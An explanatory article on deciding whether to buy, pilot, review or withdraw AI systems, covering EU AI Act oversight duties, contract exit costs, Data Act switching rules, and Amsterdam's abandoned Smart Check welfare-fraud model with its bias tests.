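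The AI Act will add one criterion that takes minutes to check, which is whether a high-risk system is listed in the EU's public database. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, a public authority that finds a system missing from the database "shall not use that system" and must tell the supplier.

### Name someone who can stop it

The same article requires deployers to give oversight of a high-risk system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Under Article 14 of the Act, suppliers must design such systems so that these people can disregard an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, or interrupt it. Deployers must also suspend the system if they have reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and must inform the supplier and the regulator without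 undue delay.

These duties apply when a system is dangerous, and most disappointing systems are not. A billing tool that wastes an hour a day would never trigger them. The Act also lets each deployer decide how to organize its oversight, so an employee could have the authority to reject one recommendation but no say in whether the organization keeps the system.

NIST asks organizations to assign responsibility for deactivating systems that don't perform consistently with their intended use, even if they aren't dangerous. Ngwu proposes that each hospital name a clinical owner for each tool, alongside a committee that includes technical, safety and legal staff. Ngwu adds that this works only if someone has the information and the authority to act.

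In the call centre, the head of operations could have the power to switch the assistant off the same day if it gives customers wrong information. A finance manager whose budget gains nothing from the assistant could decide whether to renew it. The written decision should name both people and their deputies. It should also say that switching the assistant off on reasonable suspicion is not a mistake, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the head of operations may be afraid to switch it off.

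Employers in the EU will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. They don't have to ask for agreement, but the staff who will use a system are often the first to see why it won't work. An employer that informs them before the pilot can hear about these problems while it is still free to reject the system.

### Let the pilot end by itself

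Renewals that need no reason can become routine, as happened with heart monitoring. The call assistant should therefore switch off on a fixed date unless a manager justifies keeping it by giving three figures: the minutes saved per call, the cost of errors, and the expected gain from the web form.

Article 60 of the AI Act limits how long developers may test certain high-risk systems on real cases before putting them on the market. They may test for no more than six months, with one extension of up to six months if they explain to the regulator why they need it. The rule doesn't cover buyers, but a buyer could set the same limit for its own pilots.

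The company should also minimize spending it cannot recover. It could pilot a stand-alone version of the assistant and postpone the $60,000 connection until it has the results. Staff would have to copy notes between screens, so the pilot would understate the time saved. The company could correct for this by timing the copying separately.

During the pilot, some staff should continue to handle calls without the assistant. This gives the organization a comparison and keeps the old method in use in case it decides not to deploy.

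### Agree how to leave before signing

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so that is the best time to negotiate exit terms. Suppose the company in the example bought the assistant without considering the form and looks again after one year. The $60,000 it spent on integration is now a sunk cost. Over the remaining two years, the assistant would bring in $40,000, and the form would bring in $160,000 after building costs. The company should switch unless leaving the contract costs more than the $120,000 difference.

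| Cost of ending the assistant's contract after one year | Result of switching to the form | Result of keeping the assistant | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $160,000 | $40,000 | Switch |
| One year's licence, $90,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 | Switch |
| Both remaining years' licences, $180,000 | −$20,000 | $40,000 | Keep |

In the last row, keeping the assistant is the right decision even though the company should never have bought it. Keeping it and dropping it are equally good at an exit cost of $120,000, so the company should refuse any contract that would cost more than that to leave after a year.

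Flexibility is also worth paying for. Suppose the supplier offered a choice between a fixed three-year contract and one that the company could cancel at any time but that cost 20% ($18,000) more in the first year. The flexible contract would be worth the extra money if the company saw more than a 15% chance of wanting to switch.

Once the company has paid for the integration, the comparison legitimately changes a little. The assistant needs to save only 2.75 minutes a call over the next two years to match the form, down from 3.1 at the start, so a saving of two minutes is still not enough.

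In the EU, the Data Act limits the obstacles a cloud supplier can put in the way of a customer who wants to leave, and a call assistant supplied online would normally count as a cloud service. A contract can't require more than two months' notice to start the switch. The supplier must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch itself. Customers can move to another supplier or to their own computers, or have their data erased, which suits an organization that is stopping altogether.

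The law's ban on switching charges does not, however, cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the $180,000 in the table could still be owed. Suppliers can also withhold their own trade secrets, which might include a model they have adapted to the customer's calls. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax some of the rules for custom-built services and smaller suppliers under older contracts, so a buyer should check the current text. Buyers in the United States, and British ones such as Bristol City Council, depend mainly on the terms they negotiate.

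A buyer can ask for several things the Data Act doesn't guarantee:

- A right to end the contract early for any reason, at a stated price.
- Notice before the supplier replaces the underlying model, with enough time to test the new one.
- A right to switch off features that the supplier adds later.
- The supplier's help in running the old and new methods side by side during a changeover.

A small organization whose supplier won't negotiate can still choose a monthly subscription, or a product that stores notes in a format other software can read. Even good terms help little if nobody can do the work another way, as the NHS found when a review concluded that four months was too short to replace Palantir.

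### Put the next review in the calendar

The review should use the same measurements and comparators as the original decision, updated for what has changed. Someone other than the person who approved the system should lead the review. Ngwu would also trigger a reassessment whenever the software version, the data or the patients change.

Reviewers may need older logs than the AI Act requires organizations to keep. Under the Act, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An organization that reviews its systems once a year and deletes logs after six months would have logs for only half of the year. It should keep them for longer than the time between reviews, if data protection law allows.

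Another obstacle is that an organization often can't check for discrimination without knowing people's ethnicity or health, which EU law protects as sensitive data. Since the EU's 2026 amendments, deployers may use such data to look for serious bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data would do, provided they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The amendments don't require these checks.

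If the review ends in withdrawal, the organization can phase the system out using the protocol that Packer and colleagues propose. NIST also advises organizations to have procedures for decommissioning systems safely.

A refusal should have a review date too. The company that chose the web form could look at call assistants again after a year and check whether any now saves 3.1 minutes a call, or whatever the figure has become. By then the form will have removed many of the simple calls. The remaining calls may be longer, so an assistant might save more time on each, but its cost would be spread over fewer calls.

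### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam went through most of these steps with a fraud-detection model and decided against it. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker checks each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished reporting by journalists from *MIT Technology Review* and two partners.

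In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. One internal document forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

Officials wanted to avoid repeating an earlier disaster. With the help of an algorithm, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. The city therefore chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

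The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to several variables, and the city removed some of them. In March 2022 the council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It advised the city to stop altogether, but the city went ahead.

#### The bias tests

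Before it could test for bias, the city had to decide what fairness meant. It chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would not fall more heavily on any group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by one of the partners, shows that another measure would have reversed the result. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by the city's measure it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But it was biased against Dutch applicants when measured by the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for non-Dutch ones.

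The city tried the original model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applicants it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do. They showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

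To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among applicants whose files contained errors, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. The gap between nationalities nearly vanished. The team did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

#### The pilot and the decision

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time the people it flagged were actually investigated. The journalists found that investigations increased and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right cases. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

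Openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, describes the results more favourably. According to its project page, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but could not establish whether the model discriminated.

The pilot's design may explain part of this disagreement. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current results from the old method for comparison. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications as the model. *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes staff checking the applications that the model had flagged. If that was the only human review, it could show how often the model's flags were wrong but not whether caseworkers would have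 done better.

The pilot was probably also too small to settle whether the model was biased. Suppose, with invented figures, that it covered 800 men and 800 women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many, to detect a gap of that size reliably.

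The team asked for about 12 more months. By this rough calculation the request was reasonable, but granting it would have exposed more people to needless investigations. Repeating the earlier test, in which a flag had no consequences, would have been a safer way to collect the data.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. The city had set a condition that the model must not discriminate, and the team could not be certain the model met it. The city council agreed the following April. Smart Check had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. If the forecast savings had been realistic, the project would have paid that back in about three months, so a manager could easily have argued for continuing it another year.

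Stopping was easier because the city had measured the alternative and set its condition beforehand, and one person had the authority to decide. The city had also built the model itself, so it had no supplier's contract to break, and the old method still worked. The earlier scandal helped too. Groot Wassink later told the council that it would have been hard to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that critics would have been right to object.

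The condition was too strict to be a fair test. No screening method can be guaranteed not to discriminate, and the caseworkers had already failed the city's bias test. The city could instead have required the model to be no more biased than the caseworkers, by a stated margin and over a stated number of applications. The model might still have failed that test, given the pilot's results.

When Smart Check ended, applications went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision", because the old process had biases too. The city promised a report on those biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.
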